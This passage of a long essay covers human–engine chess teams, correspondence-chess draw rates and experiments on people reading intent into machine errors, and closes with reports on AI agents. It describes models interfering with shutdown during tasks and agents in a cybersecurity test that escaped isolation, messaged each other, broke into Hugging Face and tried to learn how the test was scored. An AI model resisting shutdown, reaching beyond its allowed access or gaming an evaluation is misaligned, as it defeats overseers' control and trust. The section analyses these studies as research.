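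## Human–engine teams: what the records say about overruling the machine

In a human–engine team, also called a centaur, a player consults engines during a game and has to accept or reject every odd suggestion. The player loses points by dismissing a deep move or seeing depth in a faulty one, whereas spectators who misread Leela or AlphaGo lost nothing. If teams score better than engines playing alone, human judgement probably adds something.

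This evidence is indirect, because tournament records list moves and results but not which moves overruled an engine, or why. A player who rejects a move because it looks like a bug may leave the same game record as one who rejects it because a second engine scored it lower.

### When it pays to overrule an engine

Suppose the engine's first choice is a real mistake in a share e of positions. The player catches a share h of these mistakes and finds a better move, but also wrongly rejects a share f of the engine's good moves. If a correction gains as much as a wrong rejection loses, overruling pays when

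e·h > (1 − e)·f.

Take a player who catches half of the mistakes (h = 50%) and rejects only one good move in fifty (f = 2%):

| Engine's error rate | Mistakes corrected per 1,000 moves | Good moves spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 18 | +32 |
| 4% | 20 | 19 | +1 |
| 1% | 5 | 20 | −15 |

The player is equally skilled in every row, but goes from helping the team to hurting it as the engine improves. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reposts a comment in which the writer Gwern predicted this. Gwern argued that chess engines would inevitably keep improving, that the human would become "a net liability", and that the era of useful teams had lasted barely a decade. A player can delay becoming a liability by lowering f, for example by checking each rejection with a second engine.

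### The freestyle tournaments and Kasparov's claim about process

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed that people and computers play as partners, in "a synthesis of the best of man and machine" (Kasparov, 2010). In the first such match, in León in 1998, he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had recently beaten 4–0 without computers. Each player had an engine to catch tactical mistakes, which removed much of Kasparov's usual advantage.

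Freestyle chess went further and let any number of people use any number of computers. The main series, the PAL/CSS tournaments, had eight events on ChessBase's server between 2005 and 2008. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first with three computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They were rated 1685 and 1398, while grandmasters are usually rated above 2500.

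Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone, and also to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. Process here means how a team works with its engines, such as which positions it examines more deeply and what it does when two engines disagree.

One tournament is little evidence for such a general claim, and some later winners had unusual machines or expertise. The winner of the second event played with Hydra, a computer built for chess. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the leading engine Rybka, won the third and sixth.

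Other results fit Kasparov's claim better. Anson Williams of England won the seventh event. Juan Molina, a regular freestyle player, commented under Nastasio's *Talking modern correspondence chess* (2018) that Williams's ordinary playing strength was about 1600 and that chess ability was "largely irrelevant" to team play. Ang (2014) reported in *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* that Alcala finished second in a 2014 event, playing on his own against teams and clusters of computers.

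These cases suggest that a team doesn't need a strong chess player to win, but they are weaker evidence that process made the difference. Nobody measured the quality of a team's process separately from its results, so a team that won is assumed to have had a good process. Cramton and Zackery may have judged their engines' suggestions unusually well, or they may have prepared better openings or been lucky in that event.

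A grandmaster's confidence can also do harm. In a passage quoted by Optum, the economist Tyler Cowen blamed Hikaru Nakamura's modest freestyle results on too little trust in the machines. Nakamura had boasted that his brain was "better than Rybka on six out of seven days of the week". In the terms of the inequality above, Cowen was saying that Nakamura's f was too high. A strong player has more ideas of their own, and so more occasions to reject a good engine move.

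### Regan's comparison of teams and engines

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the quality of the moves themselves in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, which covers 4,374 performances of at least 100 moves each, including 850 by the PAL/CSS teams. Regan had Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013, search every position to a depth of 19 plies and then calculated two kinds of measure.

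The first is the move-matching rate, the percentage of moves that agree with Stockfish's first choice. The second is average error, which is how much evaluation a move gives up on average compared with Stockfish's choice. Regan left out positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. He also calculated a scaled version of the error, in which losing half a pawn counts more in a level position than in a lopsided one, because players make larger errors when the game is unbalanced.

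A team can match Stockfish's moves more often than an engine does and still have a larger average error. Suppose that over ten moves a team matches Stockfish seven times and loses 0.20 pawns on each of the other three. Its matching rate is 70% and its average error is 0.06 pawns per move. An engine that matches five times and loses 0.06 pawns on each of the other five has a matching rate of 50% and an average error of 0.03.

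Regan found a difference of this kind when he ranked the 850 team performances together with about the same number by engines from the same years. Teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 on move-matching. They did slightly worse than the engines on both versions of average error.

The matching result doesn't show that people corrected their engines. Teams often ran several engines, and a move that several of them ranked highly would be more likely to match a later engine's choice. Even in teams, people also tend to steer games into positions with fewer reasonable moves, where strong players agree more often.

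Some of the biases work against the teams. They had 60 to 90 minutes for a game, plus a few seconds per move, while many of the engine games that scored best on error allowed 120 minutes for the first 40 moves. When Regan widened the comparison to include newer engines, from the five years after the last PAL/CSS event, the teams still led on matching.

The results also depend on which engine judges the moves. Regan's earlier study (2010) used Rybka 3, which favoured the teams because many of them had played with earlier versions of Rybka. Stockfish 4 removes most of that bias, but it rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players had. Regan defends this by comparing the analysis to a net, which can show which of two lakes holds more particles even if most of them slip through. That argument works for the average quality of thousands of moves, but not for a single deep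 correction. If a player overruled an engine for a reason that Stockfish's 19-ply search missed, the study counts the move as a mismatch and probably as an error.

### Teams against engines in 2014

A later tournament, the 30-player Freestyle Battle, pitted teams against engines playing alone. Entrants could choose before each round whether to play as a team or leave the game to an engine. Arno Nickel, the correspondence grandmaster who directed the tournament, reported in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that teams led engines by 53.5 to 42.5 after 18 of the 29 rounds (Nickel, 2014).

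| | Team wins | Draws | Engine wins | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team has White | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Team has Black | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |

The teams had White more often, which raises their overall score. Averaging the two rows to correct for this gives 54%. If teams and engines were equally strong, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in eight.

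The teams' lead also depended on the opponent. A private engine called Cryptic, running on powerful hardware, played 30 of the 96 games, winning four, losing four and drawing 22. The teams won 20 games and lost 9 against all other engines.

Nickel thought the teams' advantage came mainly from exploiting a good opening, and that it almost vanished when they didn't get one. If so, people contributed mostly by preparing before the game, and their judgement of odd moves during play mattered less. He also listed ways people could help during a game, such as analysing a critical line more deeply, comparing engines, or choosing between moves that an engine scored as equal.

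In one of Nickel's examples, a player trusted the engines too much. In round nine, Erdogan Günes, playing Black against William Fuller, could have continued his attack with the check 34...Qh4+. Several engines scored this at or near 0.00. Günes played 34...Ra4 instead, which led to exchanges and an equal endgame.

The check wins. After 35.Ke2 Rg3 36.Nxc7, White's knight attacks a rook on a8, but Black ignores the threat and pushes a pawn with 36...h2. Black gets enough in return for the sacrificed rook only about ten moves later, so the engines searched the line little at first. In tests after the game, Houdini 4 took 80 minutes to show even a tiny advantage for Black after the check, and Stockfish took three minutes to find it. When someone played the first moves of the line on the board, Stockfish found the pawn push in about half a minute.

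Günes took 0.00 to mean that the engines had established a draw, when they had only failed to find a win so far. Kasparov made a similar mistake when he resigned a drawn position against Deep Blue. Fuller's engine had been analysing the check while Günes was thinking, and Fuller told him about it after the game.

People also added errors of their own. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, listed the games that blunders had spoiled. In seven of them, someone slipped with the mouse or entered the wrong move. In another, a player short of time wrongly assumed he had blundered and resigned a position that was only slightly worse.

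Molina also blamed engine bugs in two games. In a third, a Stockfish playing alone made a terrible pawn move just after leaving its prepared opening, and Nickel noted that nobody could reproduce it. Deep Blue's random rook move in 1997 looked similar. A human partner could have vetoed such a move, and catching these faults may be a person's most dependable contribution to a team.

Williams's team finished first with 20.5 points out of 29, a point ahead of Alcala, according to the final table in The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

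### The 2017 event and the shrinking gap

By 2017 the gap had almost closed. The Ultimate Challenge drew about 60 entries, and a preview quoted in the TalkChess thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* estimated that a third of them were freestyle players. An engine entry, Zor, won. The best-placed team player, who posts as Thomas A. Anderson, wrote in the thread *$20,000 ICUC* that he had come third only on tie-break.

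The order at the top is a poor measure of playing strength, though. Molina, who posts as Ozymandias, complained later in the thread that one of the players who tied for first had only the seventeenth-best performance. Some entrants were so weak that the standings depended heavily on who got to play them. Thomas Zipproth, who maintained an opening book for engines, wrote in the same thread that most wins came from errors in prepared openings or from games against the weak entrants.

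The team players disagreed about how much they still added to the engines' play. Molina accepted that a team played better than an engine but called the difference negligible and described team play as "more a question of style than one of strength". Another player, jefk, said he had compared several engines and then chosen aggressive moves at critical points. Molina replied that in one of jefk's two wins the opponent had practically lost in the opening. Patrik Schoupal, who had been fourth after 18 rounds in 2014, wrote of the engines that people could no longer "improve or suggest anything which they don't already see".

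Schoupal's admission is somewhat credible because it went against his own interest as a successful team player. But it is still an impression, and Anderson replied that he had enjoyed Schoupal's games because they contained good moves that were not the engines' first choice.

### Correspondence chess

If people can improve on an engine anywhere, it should be in correspondence chess, where players have about five days per move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, so a player can spend an evening on one strange suggestion, playing out the moves that follow, working back through them, and comparing several programs.

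The American Jon Edwards won the 32nd ICCF world championship in 2022. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) denied that the best computers had simply prevailed and wrote that strong players do not let the machine choose their moves. His main example is a 2017 game from another event, in which he played 12.Bd3 against the Russian champion Evgeny Lobanov.

Engines rejected the bishop move 12.Bd3 because White seems to lose a knight after 12...Qb6 13.Na4 Qa5+ 14.c3 Nxd4 15.Bxd4 b5. But White then has 16.Bxh7+, a bishop sacrifice beside the black king that wins by force. According to Edwards, an engine could run for days and still reject 12.Bd3, yet it confirmed the win once he made it examine the position after the sacrifice. Edwards had written a book about this type of sacrifice, so he knew to look for it.

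Here the engines undervalued the move, and a person corrected them by making them analyze the right line. Kaissa's programmers had found the reason for the 1977 rook sacrifice in the same way. Wolff Morrow, a former US correspondence champion, told Nastasio that he did this routinely. He sorted the possible moves by piece, made the engine examine ones that neither he nor the engine had considered, and often concluded that the highest-scoring move was not the best.

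Edwards gives a second example in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). Engines recommended castling on move 21, which led to an endgame he could not have won despite an extra pawn, because the defender could block the dark squares. He played 21.Rb5 instead and won a different endgame. However, he says that both examples predate neural-network engines and that "everything has changed" since.

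Team players sometimes misjudge what engines can do. In the 2018 interview, Morrow thought that programs like Leela could not catch up with the knowledge in correspondence databases. Morrow also doubted that AlphaZero would reach even the semifinals of the leading engine championship, which Leela won the following year.

### How the championship finals ended

The results of the latest finals give little support to the idea that people add much:

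| ICCF event | Games counted | Decisive games |
|---|---|---|
| 32nd final | 136 | 17 |
| 33rd final, started 2022 | 126 | 0 |
| 34th final, started 2024 | 13 | 0 |
| 2024 Candidates | 137 | 1 |

The first row comes from the full table that Edwards printed. The last-placed player, Steffen Bock, accounts for 13 of the 17 decisive games. A reader in the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* ran a couple of Bock's losses through Stockfish and found the final positions even, as one would expect if he had withdrawn. Of the 120 games that didn't involve Bock, 4 were decisive.

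The other rows come from a post in *ELO rating*, a Lichess forum thread. A final in which all players meet once has 136 games with 17 players and 120 with 16. The count of 126 matches neither, so some games were probably unfinished or missing when the poster counted. The 34th final was clearly still at an early stage. The 137 Candidates games probably come from more than one group, or include a miscount. These counting problems don't make the draw rate much less extreme.

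Edwards won two games in the 32nd final, against Bock and Miroslav Michalek. Critics object that he won neither by playing better, because one opponent entered the wrong move and the other left the tournament. Edwards writes that one win came from "a clerical error". If Bock was the one who withdrew, Michalek made the error, and it decided the title. Edwards tied for first with three others on 9 points, each with two wins, including one against Bock. The tie-break adds the full final score of every opponent a player beat and half the score of every opponent they drew with. Michalek finished on 8 points, and the other player each of Edwards's rivals beat finished on 7½, so Edwards won the tie-break by 68.25 to 68.

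Lower-rated players also report that wins have become rare. In *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE*, a 2021 TalkChess thread, Michael Freeman, who had an ICCF rating of 2530, wrote that he had won about a quarter of his games overall but only two since 2017, one of them because of a clerical error. But he also mentioned a recent game that the grandmaster Krishnan Sasikiran had won with moves the engines had not selected.

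Most of the remaining losses look like human mistakes. According to the Lichess poster, the one decisive Candidates game was lost through a blunder that was not among the engine's top five suggestions. When another user cited a loss in a qualifying event as proof that engines could still improve, the reply was that even a weak engine rejected the losing move at once, implying that the player lost by overruling the engine.

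### Two readings of the draws

The simplest explanation of these results is that people no longer add anything. Engines playing without human help draw almost as often. Molina reported more than 90% draws in an August 2017 engine tournament, although each side had only 12 minutes plus one second per move. Edwards also weakens his own case by blaming the Russian players' poor results in a team event mainly on sanctions that kept them from buying powerful computers.

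The other explanation is that what people add doesn't show up in drawn games. Nelson Hernandez, a member of Williams's 2014 team, pointed out in the *$20,000 ICUC* thread that if chess is a draw from the starting position, neither player can force a win. A player can only avoid mistakes and wait for the opponent to make one. Two teams that correct all their engines' errors would therefore draw every game, as would two teams whose engines make no serious errors to correct.

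Edwards's draw with Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final might be a case of hidden skill. After luring the a-pawn to a4, he manoeuvred for about forty moves to force Black's b-pawn to b5. The next step would have taken too long under the fifty-move rule, so he tried something else, and the game was drawn on move 119. Edwards presents the plan as beyond the engines' horizon. Perhaps it was, but random moves would also have drawn the game, provided he didn't blunder.

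Even a perfect run of draws leaves room for errors. If 126 games produce no decisive result, the true rate of decisive games could still be as high as about 2.4%, since

(1 − 0.024)¹²⁶ ≈ 0.05.

The table for the 33rd final is compatible with each side making a losing mistake in one game out of a hundred, or in one out of a thousand. A person who reduced the rate from the first figure to the second would have prevented nine out of ten losses, but the table would look the same.

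### An experiment that could separate them

Both sides have called for a test of whether an engine alone can avoid losing to correspondence players. A poster in the Lichess thread suggested entering ICCF events with Stockfish, giving it three minutes a move and drawing every game, but knew nobody "who could be bothered to do that". Edwards calls the idea that a laptop can draw with correspondence players a fantasy and says, "let them prove it." Even if the engine drew every game, the test would not show that people add nothing, because a skilled player in its place might have won a game or two.

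A better experiment would start from unbalanced positions, as the main engine championship does. Its organisers choose openings in which White has about an even chance of winning or drawing, and each pair of engines plays both sides. One side then wins a pair by 1½–½ if it converts an advantage that the other failed to convert. (Freeman still won a quarter of his games in Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting pieces, but he attributed this partly to starting positions that favour one side.)

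All entrants would need the same engines, hardware and time:

| Entrant | Who chooses the move |
|---|---|
| Engine alone | The program |
| Operator | A person who must enter the engine's first choice |
| Expert | A person who may overrule the engine |
| Random control | The engine, with its second choice substituted at random as often as the expert overrules |

The operator's results show how much people lose through mouse slips. Comparing the expert with the random control shows whether the expert picks the right moments to overrule the engine or gains only by being less predictable.

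This would take many games. Suppose the expert wins 12% of the pairs against the engine, loses 8% and ties the rest. The expected lead is then 0.04 per pair, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. For the lead to be twice its standard error, the number of pairs must be about

(2 × 0.45 / 0.04)² ≈ 500,

or 1,000 games. A finalist in the 32nd championship played 16 games in about two years.

It would be quicker to judge the disputed moves directly. Before overruling a move, the expert would write down what they thought the engine had missed, or why they suspected a fault. A much stronger engine could later check the move, and a tablebase could settle it if few pieces were left. The expert would also have to record a verdict on odd suggestions they accepted, because a player who trusts a faulty move for the wrong reason, as Günes trusted a score of 0.00, does not overrule it.

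## Experiments on when people take a machine's mistake for a choice

Game records rarely include what a player thought a strange move meant. In a laboratory, researchers can deliberately make a machine err, vary the error, and write down how people explain it. The best-known experiments of this kind come from Yale University, where people played rock-paper-scissors against a robot.

### A robot that changes its hand

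In *No fair!!* (2010), Short, Hart, Vu and Scassellati compared three versions of the robot. One played fairly, one falsely claimed to have won when it lost, and one changed its gesture after the throw so that it won. Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020) report in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* that players spoke more to the cheating robots. The experimenters took this as a sign that players saw the robot as an agent, something that acts intentionally. The changed gesture had a stronger effect than the false claim. Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) add in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* that players in both cheating groups rated the game as less fair and honest.

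So players did not simply excuse the false announcement as a malfunction, though it could have been one. A robot that misreads the player's hand will announce the wrong winner, but few faults would make it change a losing rock to winning scissors just after the player has shown paper. If more players attributed the announcement to a fault, that would explain its weaker effect, but a word count is only indirect evidence of this.

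A changed gesture also involves more movement, and movement alone can make a thing look alive. Litoiu and colleagues (2015) removed this difference by having the robot change its gesture in every version. It turned a loss into a win, a win into a loss, or either one into a tie. The same physical error looked more or less deliberate depending on what the robot gained from it. Players were more likely to see an agent when the robot cheated to win than in any other version. Turning a loss into a tie had less effect, although it also helped the robot and took a won round away from the player.

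Litoiu and colleagues concluded that people have a "cheating detector" that robots can trigger. Yasuda and colleagues tested another explanation, that any breach of social norms makes a robot look like an agent. They divided 80 people into four groups of 20, and each person played 30 rounds. The robot behaved normally except for the first two times it lost between rounds 11 and 20.

| What the robot did after losing | Share of the player's words spoken in those two rounds |
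|---|---|
| Changed its hand and claimed the win | 35% |
| Insulted the player | 15% |
| Cursed | 10% |
| Stretched its hand | 7% |

Two rounds out of 30 are about 7% of the game, so players who saw the robot stretch spoke no more than usual. After the game, two coders who did not know which group each player was in read the players' written descriptions. Players attributed more agency and more beliefs, intentions or desires to the cheating robot than to the stretching one. One player wrote that the cheating robot had "rigged the game in his own favor". The insulting and cursing robots did not differ reliably from either the stretching robot or the cheating one, so the written answers don't establish that cheating has a special effect.

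An experimenter operating the robot from outside the room had rigged the game, so the player was wrong only about who rigged it. The experiment measures how readily people attribute intent to a machine, but it provides little evidence of how often they do so by mistake.

People may take a machine's false report for a lie when money is at stake. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which a robot, Robovie, misreported how many items students had found in a scavenger hunt, and the error cost them a $20 prize. Most of the students argued with the robot, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65% of the 40 students held it at least somewhat morally accountable, though less so than a person.

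These results fit the accusation Kasparov made in 1997 after losing game two to strong moves by Deep Blue. They don't explain why his team would have seen depth in the random rook move of game one, because that move hurt the machine, and the Yale players saw less intent in errors of that kind.

### Purpose read into random behaviour

An experiment with the humanoid robot iCub comes closer to the random rook move, because the behaviour people had to explain was random. In *Robot Gaze Behavior Affects Honesty in Human-Robot Interaction*, 33 people told the robot truths and lies, and it sometimes looked up. When the experimenters asked why, 23 people said it was to convey doubt or suspicion, and five did not know. Only one suspected that the looks might be random, and that person said they did not know.

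The question encouraged this mistake, because asking why a robot looked up implies that it had a reason. Doubt is also a natural guess in a task about lying, and some participants may have meant that the designers wanted the robot to seem doubtful. Only 17 of the participants believed they were interacting with iCub live. But Kasparov's team would have started with the same kind of question, asking why Deep Blue had put its rook on d1.

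People may also take misbehaviour for intelligence. Ullman and colleagues recruited 179 people online and showed them videos of the board game Battleship, in which players try to hit each other's hidden ships. In one video a player followed the rules, and in another the player moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the shot a miss. The player was a human for some participants and a robot for others. Cheating lowered the human's intelligence rating from 4.68 to 4.48 on a seven-point scale but raised the robot's from 4.95 to 5.22.

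These changes were small, but the difference between them was statistically significant. Ullman and colleagues suggest that people found cheating surprising in a robot and therefore clever. Cheating raised the robot's rating for intentionality by only 0.38 points, compared with 0.79 for the human, so the robot's cheating did not seem especially deliberate.

### Telling an engine from a person

Kasparov's suspicion in 1997 depended on his ability to tell a human's move from a computer's. Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, tested this skill in 24 players with an average online blitz rating of 1564. Each played eight five-minute games, starting from roughly level positions at move 10. The opponent always took about ten seconds a move, so that players couldn't tell from its speed whether it was a human or a computer.

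The players played each of four opponents twice. One was a human rated about 1136, and another was Maia, an engine trained to imitate human players, set to a similar level. The others were Stockfish at full strength and a weakened Stockfish designed to play an inferior move occasionally.

| Opponent | Called an engine | Called a human | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 14 | 34 | 71% |
| Maia | 15 | 33 | 31% |
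| Weakened Stockfish | 30 | 18 | 63% |
| Full-strength Stockfish | 36 | 12 | 75% |

The players correctly judged whether their opponent was a human or an engine in 60% of the games. They called the human an engine almost as often as they called Maia one, so they could hardly tell the two apart. They did better against full-strength Stockfish, though they still took it for a person in a quarter of the games. They nearly always lost to Stockfish, so they may have recognised its strength rather than its style.

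Players also drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of mistake. Eisma and colleagues had a language model summarise the comments on each opponent. The summary for the weakened Stockfish lists a missed checkmate both as a reason to think it was human and as a reason to think it was an engine. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which some people thought a self-driving car's hard braking looked human, while others attributed it to the car's limited sensors.

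Knowing that an opponent is a machine can also change how people judge it. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), people gave feedback on Allie, a chess bot designed to play like a human. One said their opinion was "obviously affected by me knowing that I was playing a bot", and that they would not have suspected anything in a normal game. Another thought that Allie played worse when losing because it became "sort of 'demotivated'". These are single comments, but the second shows that a player can interpret weaker play as a sign of mood.

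In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) used stronger players. They recruited 14 club players rated at least 1700 and kept the 12 who could spot bots in at least 14 of 20 recorded extracts. Each of the 12 then judged ten more extracts, each ten plies long. The players identified LLAMIA, a language model connected to Leela's internal calculations, in 39% of trials, and a similar model that received Leela's output only as text in 72%.

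A score of 39% is not clearly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. If a third of the 120 judgements concerned LLAMIA, guessers would score that low or lower about one time in ten. The players' reasons are more informative. They often recognised the text-only model because its moves "felt too consistent" or it "never played a dubious move". This cue works only against machines that don't make human-looking mistakes.

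### Why one move says so little

A single move is weak evidence of whether a person or an engine chose it, because the two often choose the same move. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the paper that introduced Maia, strong versions of Leela matched human players' moves up to 46% of the time. One version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

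Suppose an observer thinks before a game that there is a 1% chance of a person secretly choosing a certain move. The machine then plays a move that a grandmaster would choose 60% of the time and that, the observer believes, an engine would choose only 3% of the time. The odds of human help rise by a factor of

0.60 / 0.03 = 20,

which takes the probability from 1% to about 17%. If engines in fact choose the move half the time, the factor is only 1.2 and the probability barely changes. The suspicion comes almost entirely from the observer's idea of what engines play, which in Kasparov's case may have come from Fritz.

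Statistical methods for catching cheats reduce this problem by using many moves. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) describes models, including Regan's, that account for each position's difficulty and the player's strength. It warns that agreement with an engine is unreliable on its own.

### Finding engine moves in human games

David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist, and his student Jordan von Hippel studied games in which an engine secretly helps a human, the reverse of Kasparov's problem. In *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*, von Hippel describes a tournament of 56 games among eight players. Before each round, the researchers told some players that they would receive Stockfish's suggestions at critical moments. Afterwards, players could accuse their opponents, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong.

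With these stakes, an accusation with probability p of being right earns an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points, so accusing gains points on average only when p is above one half. Smerdon said on a podcast that 69% of the accusations were correct, according to PedroPinhata in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*. This figure covers only the games in which players felt sure enough to risk a point.

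The best predictor of whether players accused their opponent was how many blunders they themselves had made. Players were not more suspicious of opponents who had played more engine moves. Smerdon guesses that people blame the opponent to avoid blaming themselves. This may be relevant to Kasparov, who accused IBM after resigning a game he could have drawn, although the result comes from only eight players.

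Smerdon and von Hippel then used games from the tournament in an online test. Each participant judged seven games and could see the players' approximate ratings, a graph of the engine's evaluation, and the time spent on each move. Participants could also analyse the games with their own engines. More than 4,000 people with verified ratings took part, and their judgments were correct about 54% of the time. Stronger players did better, but experience mattered more. Even those who had played for over ten years reached only 58%.

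Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players, got three out of seven. That says almost nothing about his ability, because someone who guesses will score three or lower half the time. The 45 participants who got all seven right are also poor evidence of special talent. If 4,000 people each have a 54% chance of judging a game correctly, then about

4,000 × 0.54⁷ ≈ 54

of them will get a perfect score by luck. By the time von Hippel published the list of winners, more than 10,000 people had tried the test.

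Suspicion can also depend on whether the accuser is using an engine. In preliminary results from another experiment, *Cheating in Online Chess (Part 1)*, players using an engine suspected their unaided opponents more than those opponents suspected them. Only one unaided player suspected the opponent.

### From laboratory players to grandmasters

The robot experiments apply only partly to chess. People playing rock-paper-scissors against the robot can see that it has broken the rules, and only have to decide why. A chess expert first has to decide whether the move is a mistake, and the masters in Toronto misjudged this in 1977. We therefore cannot use the Yale results to estimate how often experts mistake a good move for a bug.

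The robots also behaved socially. The one at Yale had a body and announced "Yes, I win!" Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind* reports that people became more likely to explain the robot iCub's actions by its intentions after it behaved like a human, but not after it behaved like a machine. *Beyond human-likeness*, a 2024 study that also used rock-paper-scissors, concludes that social behaviour matters more than human looks when people attribute mental states to robots. A chess engine has neither social behaviour nor human looks, so people should be less inclined to see a mind in it. However, Leela's spectators joked about trolling after seeing only its moves.

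Chess engines have a reputation for skill, but none of these experiments on errors varied the machine's reputation. *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, a brain-imaging study, shows how researchers could vary it. The experimenters told people that their rock-paper-scissors opponent was a professional player, a program that could analyse their strategy, or a person or program following a fixed script. The program that could analyse strategy was fictional. If researchers added the same random error to each version, they could test whether people see deeper thinking behind a mistake when they believe the opponent is skilled. Nate Silver's account of game one depends on an effect like this.

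Expertise seems to help only a little. In Eisma and colleagues' experiment, stronger players tended to be better at recognising full-strength Stockfish but more likely to mistake Maia for a human. With only 24 players, neither tendency was statistically significant. Von Hippel cites earlier research in which police and forensic experts were at best slightly better than novices at detecting deception. Grandmasters know far more about chess than these participants, so they could be more accurate, but Kasparov's confidence in his own judgement is not evidence of greater accuracy.

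Professional evaluators of AI systems would probably have similar trouble if they judged from behaviour alone, but many can also rerun the system or inspect its records, as Kaissa's programmers did. Smerdon's participants had engines, which they could use to check how good a move was but not to find out who had chosen it.

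## Motives read into the behaviour of AI agents, 2025–2026

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, leave much fuller records than Deep Blue did. Most write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, as they work, and evaluators can often run the same situation a thousand times. But evaluators still disagree about whether an agent misbehaved because it had a motive, misunderstood its instructions or encountered a technical fault.

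### Models that kept working when told to shut down

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. Each model was solving maths problems when it received a message that asking for the next problem would shut down its machine. OpenAI's o3 frequently interfered with the shutdown, sometimes even after the user had told it in advance to allow it. An obvious reading was that these models wanted to survive.

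Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that the instructions caused the behaviour instead. The user had asked for answers to all the problems, and a shutdown would prevent the model from submitting them, so its orders conflicted. For Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025), they built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version. A run counted as compliant only if the model's next action was the request that triggered the shutdown.

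| What the user told Gemini 2.5 Pro | When the shutdown came | Complied at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown | During the task | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and you must allow it | During the task | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | During the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | During the task | 100% |
| Nothing about a shutdown | After the task | 100% |

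This measure is stricter than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage. The 93% of runs that failed in the first version include some in which the model only tried to submit its answers early or save its work. o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

The last two rows are the best evidence about motive. A model that valued its own survival should resist more when it faces deletion and keep resisting after it has finished its work. Gemini did neither, and its chain of thought also suggested that its motive was to complete the task. Whenever it failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote that it had to finish the problems or at least keep its progress.

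Gemini's text also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was a trick and part of the real challenge. This happened in 33% of the failed runs without a warning and in 89% of the smaller number with a warning. Another copy of Gemini counted these cases, and people checked a sample. The researchers compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Many players would assume that the announcement was part of the puzzle.

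On this account, the resistance was a quirk that arose because developers train models to finish tasks and the original instructions did not give the shutdown priority. The re-test used much the same method as Kaissa's programmers had in 1977, changing one thing and watching what the program did.

The experiment could not rule out a weak preference for survival, though. The researchers added the threat of deletion only to instructions that already produced full compliance, so a preference too weak to override a clear order would not have shown up. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance would have been a more sensitive test. As with the unbroken run of draws in correspondence chess, a perfect record also doesn't prove that failures never happen. A thousand compliant runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

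Google DeepMind's researchers accepted that a mild preference for survival might exist and that a larger sample might turn up some resistance. They concluded only that this test was too noisy to measure such a preference.

Palisade had meanwhile tried its own clearer instructions. These reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often interfered. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's test, Palisade's wording worked less well than theirs. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models and confirms that the strength and clarity of the instruction matter. But the models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where the developer's standing instructions go. Clarity alone does not easily explain this, since an instruction from the developer should leave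 less doubt about what comes first.

The two sides now largely agree about the motive. Palisade's researchers also attribute the behaviour mainly to something like a drive to complete the task, not to a general wish to survive. The two sides differ on how reassuring this is. A commenter under the re-test pointed out that the warning in the second version was hardly ambiguous. Someone told before a maths quiz to let another person take their pen would not hide it. Ambiguity therefore explains the 93% failure rate better than it explains the 16% that remained after the warning.

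### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An early explanation, which The Decoder repeated, was that the agents wanted to "steal solutions" to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought.

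Their first evidence is that the agents already knew how to get the data they were asked for. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct data for any task.

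However, the agents had read the research paper describing the test and believed that a scorer would check how each of them had obtained its data. An answer key was therefore of limited use to them, because they still needed a way to get an answer accepted. OpenAI did not check how the data was obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the data they had.

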